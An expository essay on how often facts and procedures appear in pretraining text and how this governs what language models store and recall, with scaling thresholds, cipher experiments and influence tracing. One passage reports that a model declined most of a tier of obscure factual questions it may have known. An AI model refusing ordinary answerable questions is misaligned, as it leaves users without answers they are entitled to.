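The predictor, SMI, was tested on 24 models with between 14 million and 176 billion parameters, using 12,671 facts and 20 wordings of each question. For every model with more than 1 billion parameters, SMI had an $R^2$ above 0.7, meaning that it explained more than 70% of the variation in accuracy. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, $R^2$ was 0.86, compared with 0.60 for a simple count of shared documents on a logarithmic scale. The difference was greatest for rare facts. For the fifth of facts with the fewest shared documents, SMI explained 76% of the variation in that model's accuracy, while the simple count explained only 5%.

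These figures make the predictor look more precise than it is. Jiang and colleagues grouped facts with similar scores and averaged their accuracy before fitting the line, so the high $R^2$ measures how well the line fits group averages and is much weaker evidence of how well it predicts recall of any one fact. They also fitted a separate line for each model, so forecasting a new model's accuracy requires assuming where its line will fall. Adjusting for size adds only 0.003 to 0.004 to $R^2$, because the exponent barely changes, from 1.033 for a model with 1 billion parameters to 1.027 for one with 176 billion.

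Distinctive facts complicate any ranking of domains by the amount of text, because a field with its own vocabulary may need fewer exposures per fact than one that uses everyday words. For instance, the name of an uncommon drug might appear almost nowhere except beside the condition it treats. However, Jiang and colleagues tested only short facts about named things, so their results may not apply to a procedure with twenty steps.

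### Counting exposures in a recent model's full training text

Until recently, few of these counts came from the complete training text of an up-to-date model. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo 3 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, artworks and products) from the database Wikidata and counted how often each entity appeared in the training text. They kept the 200 most common and the 200 least common of each type, 2,000 in all.

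They then asked the models which of two names was more popular, and built a ranking from the answers. Its rank correlation with exposure averaged 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one. Within the rare group, the correlations dropped to 0.28 and 0.31. Some of that drop is expected, because a sample taken from the two extremes is easy to rank overall. The models could reliably tell a famous name from an obscure one, but they were much worse at ordering the obscure ones.

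Mozafari and colleagues asked about popularity and did not test whether the models knew any facts about these names. Their work is useful here mainly as a check on page views, the measure behind PopQA. Page views had a correlation of 0.76 with exposure across the whole sample, but only 0.10 among the rarest names. Page views may therefore be a poor measure of how often the most obscure subjects in PopQA appeared in a model's training data.

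Page views may still be the best measure available for a model whose training text is secret. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probabilities that 22 models assigned to the names themselves, and found an average rank correlation of 0.70. It also found that the correct answer in common question sets is often more obscure than the wrong options. A model that assigns higher probabilities to famous names would therefore lose marks on rare facts in a multiple-choice test, including some it could otherwise recall.

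### What current models store and what they can recall

The leading models of the past year or so are far better than BLOOM at storing rare facts, at least those found on Wikipedia. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles and tried to separate facts a model had never stored from those it had stored but couldn't retrieve.

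To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model might correctly say where Oasis first played but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

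GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning first. The leading models stored popular facts only a few percentage points more often than rare ones. In recall, the gap between popular and rare facts often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions.

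Some of the difference between storage and recall comes from how Calderon and colleagues define them. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, and as known only if it passes all four questions. These definitions can't easily explain the difference between popular and rare facts, because they apply equally to both. For facts on Wikipedia, then, rarity still affects current models, but mostly by making stored facts harder to retrieve. If so, developers could improve recall of those facts without adding any text about them.

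The result may not extend to facts that are missing from Wikipedia. Developers tend to include Wikipedia in their training data and sometimes repeat it, so every fact in the test probably appeared at least a few times in good-quality text. A model might not store a service procedure at all if it appears in only one scanned manual.

Scores are much lower on *AA-Omniscience*, a closed-book test that covers several domains. When it launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, each answering 39% of the questions correctly. When GPT-5 didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time and otherwise mostly declined to answer; for Grok 4 the figure was 64%. Wrong answers therefore made up about 49% of GPT-5's responses and 39% of Grok 4's. These scores are almost a year old, and newer models may do better. The scores also don't show how much of the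 failure is due to rarity, because outsiders can't count how often each fact appears in the models' secret training text.

A model's overall score in a field can also hide poor performance on the field's rarer topics. Badhe and colleagues describe models that do well on standard bar exam questions but invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. They also cite MIMIC-RD, a study in which open models failed to identify about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt listed the relevant signs and symptoms. Rare diseases are also hard for doctors to diagnose, so some of those failures would probably remain even if the models had trained on more text.

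## Why larger models learn rarer facts

A model stores what it learns in its parameters, which can hold far less than its training text contains. Whether it learns a rare fact therefore depends on how many parameters it has and on what else in the text competes for their capacity.

### How much a model can store

Researchers measure capacity in bits. One bit records a choice between two equally likely options, so it takes about 3.6 bits to store someone's birth month and about 7.6 to store which of 200 cities they were born in.

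Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured language models' capacity to store facts using biographies of invented people. A program chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun at random, so that a model couldn't guess them, then wrote the biography in varied sentences. Each biography contained about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these biographies, then calculated how much each model had stored from its loss on the facts.

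When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models could store about 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures, the maximum dropped to about 1 bit. Changing the models' design made little difference at 1,000 exposures. Even models with 32 "experts", which use under a tenth of their parameters for any one token, stored about three quarters as much per parameter as ordinary models. The models could also use the facts they had stored, since after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half.

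At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

Other experiments give different figures. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small models on random strings of tokens. They calculated how many bits it would take to write down the strings with and without the model, and counted the difference as the amount the model had stored. As they added strings, storage rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and a different family of small models, and got 0.78 bits per parameter.

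Some of this variation probably comes from what the researchers counted. For example, Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn how to write the sentences, and none of that counted towards the 2 bits. In all three studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, though no single constant applies to every model and every kind of data. The theory below depends only on that rough proportionality.

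Even the highest figure is tiny compared with the amount of text in a modern training run. Morris and colleagues mention a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it has about one bit of storage for every 520 tokens. When they trained their own models on web text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached their storage capacity. Models trained on more text than that memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text from outside the training set.

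### What a full model leaves out

Gu and colleagues worked out which facts a model should store when it can't store everything. They assume that training allocates the model's capacity in the way that lowers its average loss the most. The problem is then like packing a knapsack, because capacity used for one thing is unavailable for another.

Suppose a fact comes up in a fraction $f$ of the predictions a model makes during training. Storing one bit of the fact saves one bit of loss each time the fact comes up, which lowers the average loss by $f$ bits per prediction.

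The model could instead use that bit to get better at predicting ordinary web text. Loss on web text falls as a power law as models grow. If $M$ is the model's capacity, then

$$L_{\text{web}}(M)=C+A\,M^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the loss that no model could remove, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers estimate from real models. The value of one more bit is the steepness of this curve:

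$$-\frac{dL_{\text{web}}}{dM}=\alpha A\,M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Storing the fact pays off only if $f$ is larger than this. The threshold frequency, below which a model of a given size doesn't learn a fact, is therefore

$$f_{\text{thres}}\propto M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

This version assumes that web text makes up nearly all of the training mixture. If its share is smaller, the value of learning it shrinks in proportion.

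A small model still hasn't learned some very common patterns in web text, so using an extra bit of capacity on them reduces its loss more than storing a rare fact would. A larger model has already learned those patterns, so an extra bit reduces its loss less, and storing rarer facts becomes worthwhile. The exponent is greater than 1, so the threshold frequency for learning a fact falls faster than the model grows. The theory also implies that a model can fail to learn anything from a small dataset even when it has enough capacity to store all of it.

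### Testing the threshold with invented biographies

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies, similar to Allen-Zhu and Li's, with educational web text. In one set of runs, they trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies making up 10% to 40% of the mixture. Recall stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose quickly to above 60%. That size was larger when biographies made up a smaller share of the mixture.

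Changing the share at a fixed model size had a similar effect. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, and improved steadily once they made up more than 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost none of the facts when the share was 30% and about 80% of them when it was 40%.

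Below the threshold, longer training barely helped. With the share at 20%, Gu and colleagues extended the smaller model's training to 512 billion tokens. The model trained on each biography about 3,000 times but still recalled almost none of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which had no web text to learn, needed only 1,000 exposures to reach capacity. The smaller model also had enough capacity for the biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held 140 million bits, and all 320,000 biographies come to roughly 15 million if they contain about as much information as Allen-Zhu and Li's.

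To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues split 10,000 biographies into 100 groups and made some groups far more frequent than others. The biographies made up 1% of the training text. For each model size, they found the frequency at which recall fell below 80%. This threshold was proportional to model size to the power of −1.152. They estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.283 from the loss on web text, so the theory predicts an exponent of about −1.283.

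If the threshold falls as model size to the power of $-b$, a fact that is ten times rarer needs a model $10^{1/b}$ times larger, which is about 7.4 times with the measured exponent and about 6 times with the predicted one. The invented ferret dose from the first section was 16 times rarer per token in the later run than in the earlier one. If the earlier model was just large enough to learn it, the later model would have to be about 9 to 11 times larger.

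An exponent of 1 would mean that the threshold is inversely proportional to model size. The measured exponent, 1.152, exceeds 1 by only about half as much as the predicted exponent, 1.283. The experiment is therefore good evidence for a power law with an exponent a little above 1, but weaker evidence for this particular derivation.

No real specialised field makes up 30% of a model's training text, but these models were very small, and even at a 30% share, each biography came up only about once every 110 million tokens. If the measured exponent held over a hundredfold increase in model size, a model with 7 billion parameters could learn a fact that came up about once every 20 billion tokens. This figure is only a rough guide because it extrapolates far beyond the sizes tested.

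Gu and colleagues also tested the theory on real facts, using PopQA and three families of open models (Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2). For each model, they found the number of Wikipedia page views above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. This threshold generally fell as models got larger, roughly following a power law. The slope differed between families, which they attributed to differences in design and training data. Mozafari and colleagues also found that page views are a poor proxy for exposures among the rarest names. The results are therefore stronger evidence that larger models learn rarer facts than they are for the size of the exponent.

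Facts in a real field appear at many different frequencies, so recall should improve gradually as models grow and the frequency threshold falls, rather than in one jump. Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to apply separately to each piece of knowledge, including procedures, since they found a similar jump when models learned to calculate the slope of a line. To help a model learn rare facts, the theory suggests training on fewer of them or wording them more briefly, so that each one appears more often.

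### When share matters and when the count does

A domain's share of the pretraining data matters most when the model is short of capacity. Adding web text then makes a rare fact less worth storing, and repeating the whole mixture doesn't change the fact's value relative to the web text. If the model has plenty of capacity but the text is limited, the number of examples of the fact matters instead.

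Michaud and colleagues derive both cases from their quantization model, where $p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ is again the share of tokens that need chunk $k$. If each chunk takes up $c$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters has room for the $N/c$ most common ones. The rarest chunk that it learns then has a frequency of

$$p_{N/c}\propto \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

This is the same threshold law that Gu and colleagues got from the knapsack, and the amount of training text doesn't appear in it.

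Michaud and colleagues assume that when data is limited, a model needs at least $\tau$ examples of a chunk to learn it. A training set of $D$ examples contains about $D\,p_k$ that involve chunk $k$, so the model learns the chunk if $D\,p_k\ge\tau$. Doubling the training set while halving the chunk's share would not change whether the model learns the chunk, because the number of examples would stay the same.

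In an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, more exposures did help models learn from a small share of useful text. Useful biographies made up one eighth of the training text, and the rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that most never appeared. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than models given the same 100 exposures without the extra text. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less than those 100-exposure models. Gu and colleagues' model did not benefit in this way from 3,000 exposures, although biographies made up a larger share of its training text.

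The difference probably comes from the rest of the mixture. A fact about a person who appears at most once is hardly worth storing, so the extra biographies slowed learning without taking up much capacity, whereas educational web text always contains something else worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried filling the remaining seven eighths with repeated biographies of just 1,000 people. This did no harm, presumably because a model learns about so few people quickly and needs little capacity to store the facts. Models could therefore perform quite differently in two domains with the same share, depending on what the developer mixes them with.

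The leading models probably miss the rarest facts more because those facts appear too rarely in training than because the models lack capacity. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits, more than 100 times what Allen-Zhu and Li estimate Wikipedia and textbooks contain. But a model with spare capacity may still not learn a fact if its exposures to that fact are further apart than Chang and colleagues' learnability threshold.

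### Whether skills come in separate pieces

The order of learning in the quantization model is easiest to derive if we assume that a language model either has a skill or doesn't, and can learn each skill without the others.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task they had designed to fit it. The task consisted of 500 puzzles, some much more frequent than others. In each puzzle, a small network had to compute whether three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The networks learned the puzzles roughly from most to least frequent, and learned each one abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly. The results were noisier when model size varied than when the amount of data did, possibly because a network's random starting values affected which puzzles it learned.

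Real text fits the assumptions less well. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens from The Pile. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. They call the latter tokens "polygenic", after traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that predicting them takes several chunks of knowledge. That may be right, but the loss could also improve gradually if knowledge didn't come in chunks, so the result doesn't establish that skills are discrete.

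The same models provide another estimate of $\alpha$. Loss fell with model size to the power of about −0.083 for the first six models. Michaud and colleagues left out the largest because it didn't fit the line. If $\alpha$ is 0.083 instead of 0.283, a fact that is ten times rarer needs a model 8.4 times as large instead of 6 times, so the threshold law isn't very sensitive to the value of $\alpha$.

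The assumption of independence is also doubtful. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes a "Domino" model, in which a skill starts to improve only after a more common one is fully learned. This model predicts that loss falls at the same rate with training steps as with model size, which seems to fit published results better than the quantization model's prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* doesn't present the Domino model as a full description either.

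Independence is a reasonable assumption for isolated facts, since knowing one stranger's birthday doesn't help with another's, but it is less plausible for skills. For example, working out a drug dose from an animal's weight takes arithmetic and reading, which are common in pretraining data, as well as knowledge of the drug's dosage. A model could become much better at such a task without learning anything new about the drug.

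### Questions sorted by obscurity

The threshold experiments used small models and invented people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters on real facts. Its 1,400 questions are divided into seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for facts such as the year a museum was founded, and 345 ask for a computer scientist's research area and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors. Li chose facts that a model couldn't work out by reasoning, then dropped 89 questions from the scoring, mostly because they could refer to more than one person or thing.

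Li assigned questions to tiers using six models of increasing ability. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's model answered it correctly and the previous tier's model didn't. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six models answered correctly.

| Tier | Model that defines it | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 7.2 points |
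| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unknown | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None | 2.2 points |

The gains were measured on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Tier 1 gains little because even small models can answer most of it. Tiers 3 to 5 improve a great deal, while tiers 6 and 7 have barely begun to improve. Accuracy on each tier follows an S-shaped curve, and each successive tier's curve rises at a larger model size. Averaged over all the tiers, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase ($R^2$ = 0.91).

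The steps between tiers partly result from how the tiers were made, because Li sorted questions by which models answered them correctly. Li also discarded the roughly 15% of questions that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong. The overall link between size and accuracy is better evidence, since Li used only five of the 93 models to define the tiers. Even so, choosing questions that large models can answer and small ones can't tends to make size look more important than it is.

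More surprisingly, Li found that among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a given size rose by only 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval (−0.04 to 0.33) that includes zero. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, scores at a given size rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently made small models much better at difficult reasoning without much increasing the number of obscure facts they know.

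If this is right, better training methods won't help much in a domain that depends on rare facts. With the same mixture of training text, models won't learn facts that are ten times rarer until developers build models six to eight times larger. A domain that depends mostly on reasoning could improve much sooner.

The test also shows that fame doesn't make every fact about a subject well known. For subjects with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%. For the most obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%. Fame increases mentions of a bridge's name much more than mentions of the year it opened. Models recognised 44% of researchers in programming languages and 18% of those in computer architecture, even though the computer architecture researchers had more citations on average. Li suggests that programming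 languages attract more tutorials, blog posts and course notes, but didn't measure this directly.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a single-author preprint. An AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the author's direction. Two outside readers found that the scoring in an earlier version didn't match the paper's description. The revised version no longer deducts points for wrong answers, which changed some results considerably. On tier 7, every model had scored near zero, and the typical score is now about 8%.

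Refusals are a bigger problem when comparing models. Li gives no credit for declining to answer, so refusals lower a model's score even when it knows the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, compared with 72.6% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the older model declined 15%. If newer open models also decline more often, some of their gains in knowledge wouldn't show up in Li's trend over time. SimpleQA, another test of facts, also shows almost no improvement at a given size, although Li had scores for only ten models.

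### The quadrillion-parameter forecast

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* made a much more pessimistic forecast in 2022 from a similar straight line. Kandpal and colleagues took the questions in Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on them against the logarithm of model size. The line fitted very well ($R^2$ = 0.98), and they extended it to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people, or a strong system trained for the task. The estimate is a quadrillion parameters ($10^{15}$) in the introduction but more than a quintillion ($10^{18}$) in the results section.

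No known model is close to either size. Li's highest estimate for a commercial model is about 5.3 trillion parameters, for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a range of 1.7 to 17 trillion. No one seems to have asked a current model the same rare questions, so the forecast hasn't been tested directly. The closest evidence is Calderon and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of a set of Wikipedia facts and could recall most of them without reasoning first. Those were different questions, but the result suggests that a quadrillion parameters was far too high an estimate for facts of that kind.

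One reason is that the forecast compared the BLOOM models against a very high standard. The models had to answer from memory, while the people and the trained system could consult text.

Extrapolating along the straight line is also risky if accuracy on rare facts follows an S-shaped curve, because the slope near the bottom is a poor guide to how soon the curve will steepen. The best models answer about 28% of Li's tier 7, for example, and open models gain 2.2 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 90% would take a model $10^{28}$ times larger than today's best. Models with under a billion parameters score near zero on tier 3, and someone who had only those models would probably have thought high accuracy there was just as far off, but the largest open models now score up to 97%.

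## Skills that rarely appear in text

Most of the evidence so far concerns facts. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday, so it has to have stored it. Procedures could be different, because someone who has learned long multiplication can multiply two numbers they have never seen together. If models learn procedures in this general way, a rare skill could improve whenever the common skills it depends on do, and a domain with little text need not fall far behind. If they learn each version of a procedure separately, rare skills should lag much as rare facts do.

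### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

In an early study, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that even performance on multiplication depended on how often the numbers appeared in the training data. They counted how often each number appeared in The Pile and tested three models trained on it with questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100, the second was from 1 to 50, and a few solved examples usually came before the question.

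With two solved examples, the largest model, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), got 36% of the multiplication questions right. Its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number in the question was among the most common tenth than when it was among the rarest tenth, although even the rare numbers appeared millions of times. On addition questions, the model got 88% right and the gap was 16.8 points. The gap disappeared when the model converted decades to years after eight solved examples. That task only requires putting a zero on the end of the number, and the model was right 99.6% of the time.

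Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused these gaps. Common numbers tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, so the gaps probably come partly from difficulty. GPT-J is also far weaker than current models. A better test would compare tasks that are equally hard but appear in text at very different rates.

### A cipher with 25 settings

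In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used the shift cipher as such a test. The cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "dog" becomes "fqi", and with a shift of 13 it becomes "qbt". To decode a message, you move each letter back by the same number of places. Anyone who can decode one of the 25 possible shifts can decode the rest.

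Some shift ciphers are much more common on the web than others. Puzzle forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, Julius Caesar used 3, and people explaining ciphers often choose 1. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common as a shift of 2.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode 100 sentences from a news site written in a shift cipher, after telling it the shift and showing it one example. It decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded only 2% with a shift of 2, and less than 3% with each of the remaining shifts. The difficulty of the task can't explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 1 or 3.

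GPT-4's answers were on average 3.4 single-character changes away from the correct sentence with a shift of 13, and 68.4 changes away with a shift of 10. The gap is too large to be a small weakness exaggerated by scoring whole sentences, where one wrong letter makes the whole answer count as wrong.

GPT-4 did better with cipher shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in C4, the text collection in which McCoy and colleagues counted examples. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4. They also note that shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in explanations of ciphers, while 13 appears mostly in forum posts. Perhaps a model learns more from an explanation of the method than from another coded message.

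GPT-4's mistakes offer a clue to how it produced its answers. With a shift of 10, it sometimes gave a famous quotation, such as "To be or not to be", that had nothing to do with the message. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

Here the input is the coded message and the output is a possible decoding. The first factor on the right measures how well the decoding fits the message, and the second measures how probable the decoding is in ordinary text. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong sentence, and the second wouldn't matter. When a model has learned the cipher poorly, the first factor doesn't rule out the wrong sentences, so the model tends to produce a common one. The formula describes the pattern of answers, and McCoy and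 colleagues don't claim that models calculate the two factors separately.

### The task, the answer and the question

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in cipher experiments where McCoy and colleagues varied three things that are easy to confuse: how common the task is, how probable the correct output is as text, and how probable the input is.

| What varied | Task | Common or probable case | Rare or improbable case |
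|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Task | Sort words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
| Output | Decode a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence: 51% | Scrambled sentence: 13% |
| Input | Encode with a shift of 13 | Ordinary sentence: 21% | Scrambled sentence: 11% |
| Input | Give a public figure's birthday | Often mentioned: 99% | Rarely mentioned: 23% |

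The sorting experiment used numbers as a control. Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in C4 as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned at similar rates. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%), so sorting backwards isn't hard for it in general.

The probability of the input had little or no effect on most of the procedures but a very large effect on birthdays, roughly as we would expect if models store facts one by one and apply procedures more generally. A model needs to have learned about a particular person to give their birthday, but once it has learned to reverse lists, it can reverse a list of almost any words. Razeghi and colleagues' multiplication results look more like the birthday results, which suggests that GPT-J may have partly recalled products as if they were facts.

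In the journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), four of the five models tested were most accurate, or had a clear spike in accuracy, at a shift of 13. Claude 3 had that spike too, but decoded some rare shifts well. A model can therefore learn something close to the general method from text in which three shifts dominate.

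In these experiments, the models mostly had to answer straight away. McCoy and colleagues expected step-by-step prompts to raise the scores. They claimed only that rare tasks are harder for models than common ones, not that models can't do them.

### What changes when a model reasons first

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in steps, which made it a good test of how far reasoning helps. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested an early version, o1-preview, on many of the same tasks.

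o1 closed most of the gap between common and rare tasks. On acronyms, for example, it scored 100% when joining the first letters of a list of words and 99.9% when joining the second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

Scores that close to 100% leave no room for a gap, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with "i", and it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also tested ciphers on less probable sentences, and o1 did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Its accuracy on the cipher still depended heavily on the probability of the output, ranging from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

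o1 also generated far more reasoning tokens for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common versions, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. On the other three pairs of tasks, it used about the same number for each version.

A plausible explanation is that o1 broke each rare task into common steps. Anyone who can recite the alphabet and count to 12 can decode a message shifted by 12 letters without having practised it. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, so McCoy and colleagues could count the reasoning tokens but couldn't read them to check this. The version they tested is also two years old, and current reasoning models may have much smaller gaps on tasks this simple.

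### Learning to calculate a slope

These tests compared finished models, whose developers had chosen the training text. Gu and colleagues instead controlled how much text about a procedure their models trained on. The procedure was calculating the slope of the line between two points, $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$. In OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every document containing the word "slope" with clean worked examples. They then mixed the collection with educational web text in different proportions.

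The result resembled the threshold they had found for facts. Models hardly learned to calculate slopes until the share of mathematical text or model size passed a certain point, and then accuracy rose quickly.

The models seemed to learn a method for solving slope problems. In a typical run with 40% mathematical text, the model trained on fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems. It answered 60% of randomly chosen problems correctly, far more than it could have memorised.

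Gu and colleagues saw the same kind of threshold when models had to find the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99. There are $10^{60}$ possible lists, and a model with 70 million parameters reached 60% accuracy after training on fewer than 3,500 of them. That is less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing 99 would be right for about 26% of random lists, but 60% is still well above that.

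The experiment doesn't show which text made the difference. When Gu and colleagues raised the share of OpenWebMath, they added both slope examples and other mathematics. The models may have needed more slope examples or more practice with subtraction and division. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the number of slope examples while keeping the other mathematics fixed.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

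Another approach is to ask which training documents made a model's answer more likely. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and scored 5 million pretraining documents for their influence on each answer.

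The exact way to measure a document's influence is to delete it, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do that 5 million times, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the result with an influence function:

$$\text{influence}(x)=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x)$$

$L(x)$ is the model's loss on document $x$, and $-\nabla L(x)$ is the direction in which training on it pushes the parameters. $H$ describes how steeply the loss on all the training text curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where moving the parameters would make predictions on other documents much worse. $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer, and $\nabla f$ gives the effect of the adjusted push on that probability. A document with a large positive score made the answer more likely.

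Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which had to answer more obscure questions. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% with the smaller model and zero with the larger one. A partial search of documents outside the top 500 found the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 two-step arithmetic questions, so missing answers don't fully explain the low figures.

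The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show the method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope answer usually influenced the others in a similar way, while the answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. The models also depended less on any single document for reasoning than for factual questions.

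Ruis and colleagues had to make large simplifications to estimate these scores. They treated the model's layers as independent, ignored the parameters of its attention mechanism (which combines information from different words), and left out the effects of fine-tuning. In one direct check, they removed the most influential documents from a fine-tuning dataset and retrained the smaller model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random. This is good evidence that the method finds documents that matter, though fine-tuning is a much easier case than pretraining.

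The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining text. The models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample, which would make their reasoning look more general than it is. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were clearly relevant and because similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning mostly didn't produce the same pattern. I put more weight on the difference between factual and mathematical questions than on any one document's score.

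 For one mathematical question, the top-ranked document had nothing to do with the problem.

The results also don't conflict with Gu and colleagues' threshold. Ruis and colleagues found that a model doesn't need to have trained on a particular slope problem to solve it, but the documents that influenced its answer still showed how to calculate slopes. Documents that influenced answers to one kind of mathematical question mostly didn't influence answers to other kinds. Ruis and colleagues chose methods that the models already applied correctly at least 80% of the time, so the study doesn't show how a model learns a method that rarely appears in its training text.

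Two other studies address that question more directly by training models on procedural data, which are sequences that a simple algorithm generates. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short period of this training improved later pretraining on language, code and mathematics. The data had no subject matter, so the models must have learned something more general than subject knowledge. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that specific types of procedural data improved particular reasoning abilities. Models can therefore learn some parts of a skill from unrelated text, but which parts they learn depends on the type of text.

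### Which skills need their own examples

The more a skill relies on details that nobody could work out, the more it depends on how often it appears in the training data. Decoding a cipher with a shift of 12 requires almost no such details once the prompt has explained the cipher, but servicing an uncommon machine requires many. A model can learn from text about other machines how to drain a fluid or tighten a row of bolts, but it can't deduce the correct torque, or that a badly placed valve has to be closed first. These are facts within a procedure, and a model has to memorize them or get them from a manual.

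Many professional tasks, such as working out a drug dose, combine facts that rarely appear in text with a procedure that appears often. If the vet supplies the recommended amount per kilogram for a ferret, the rest of the calculation is the same as for a dog.

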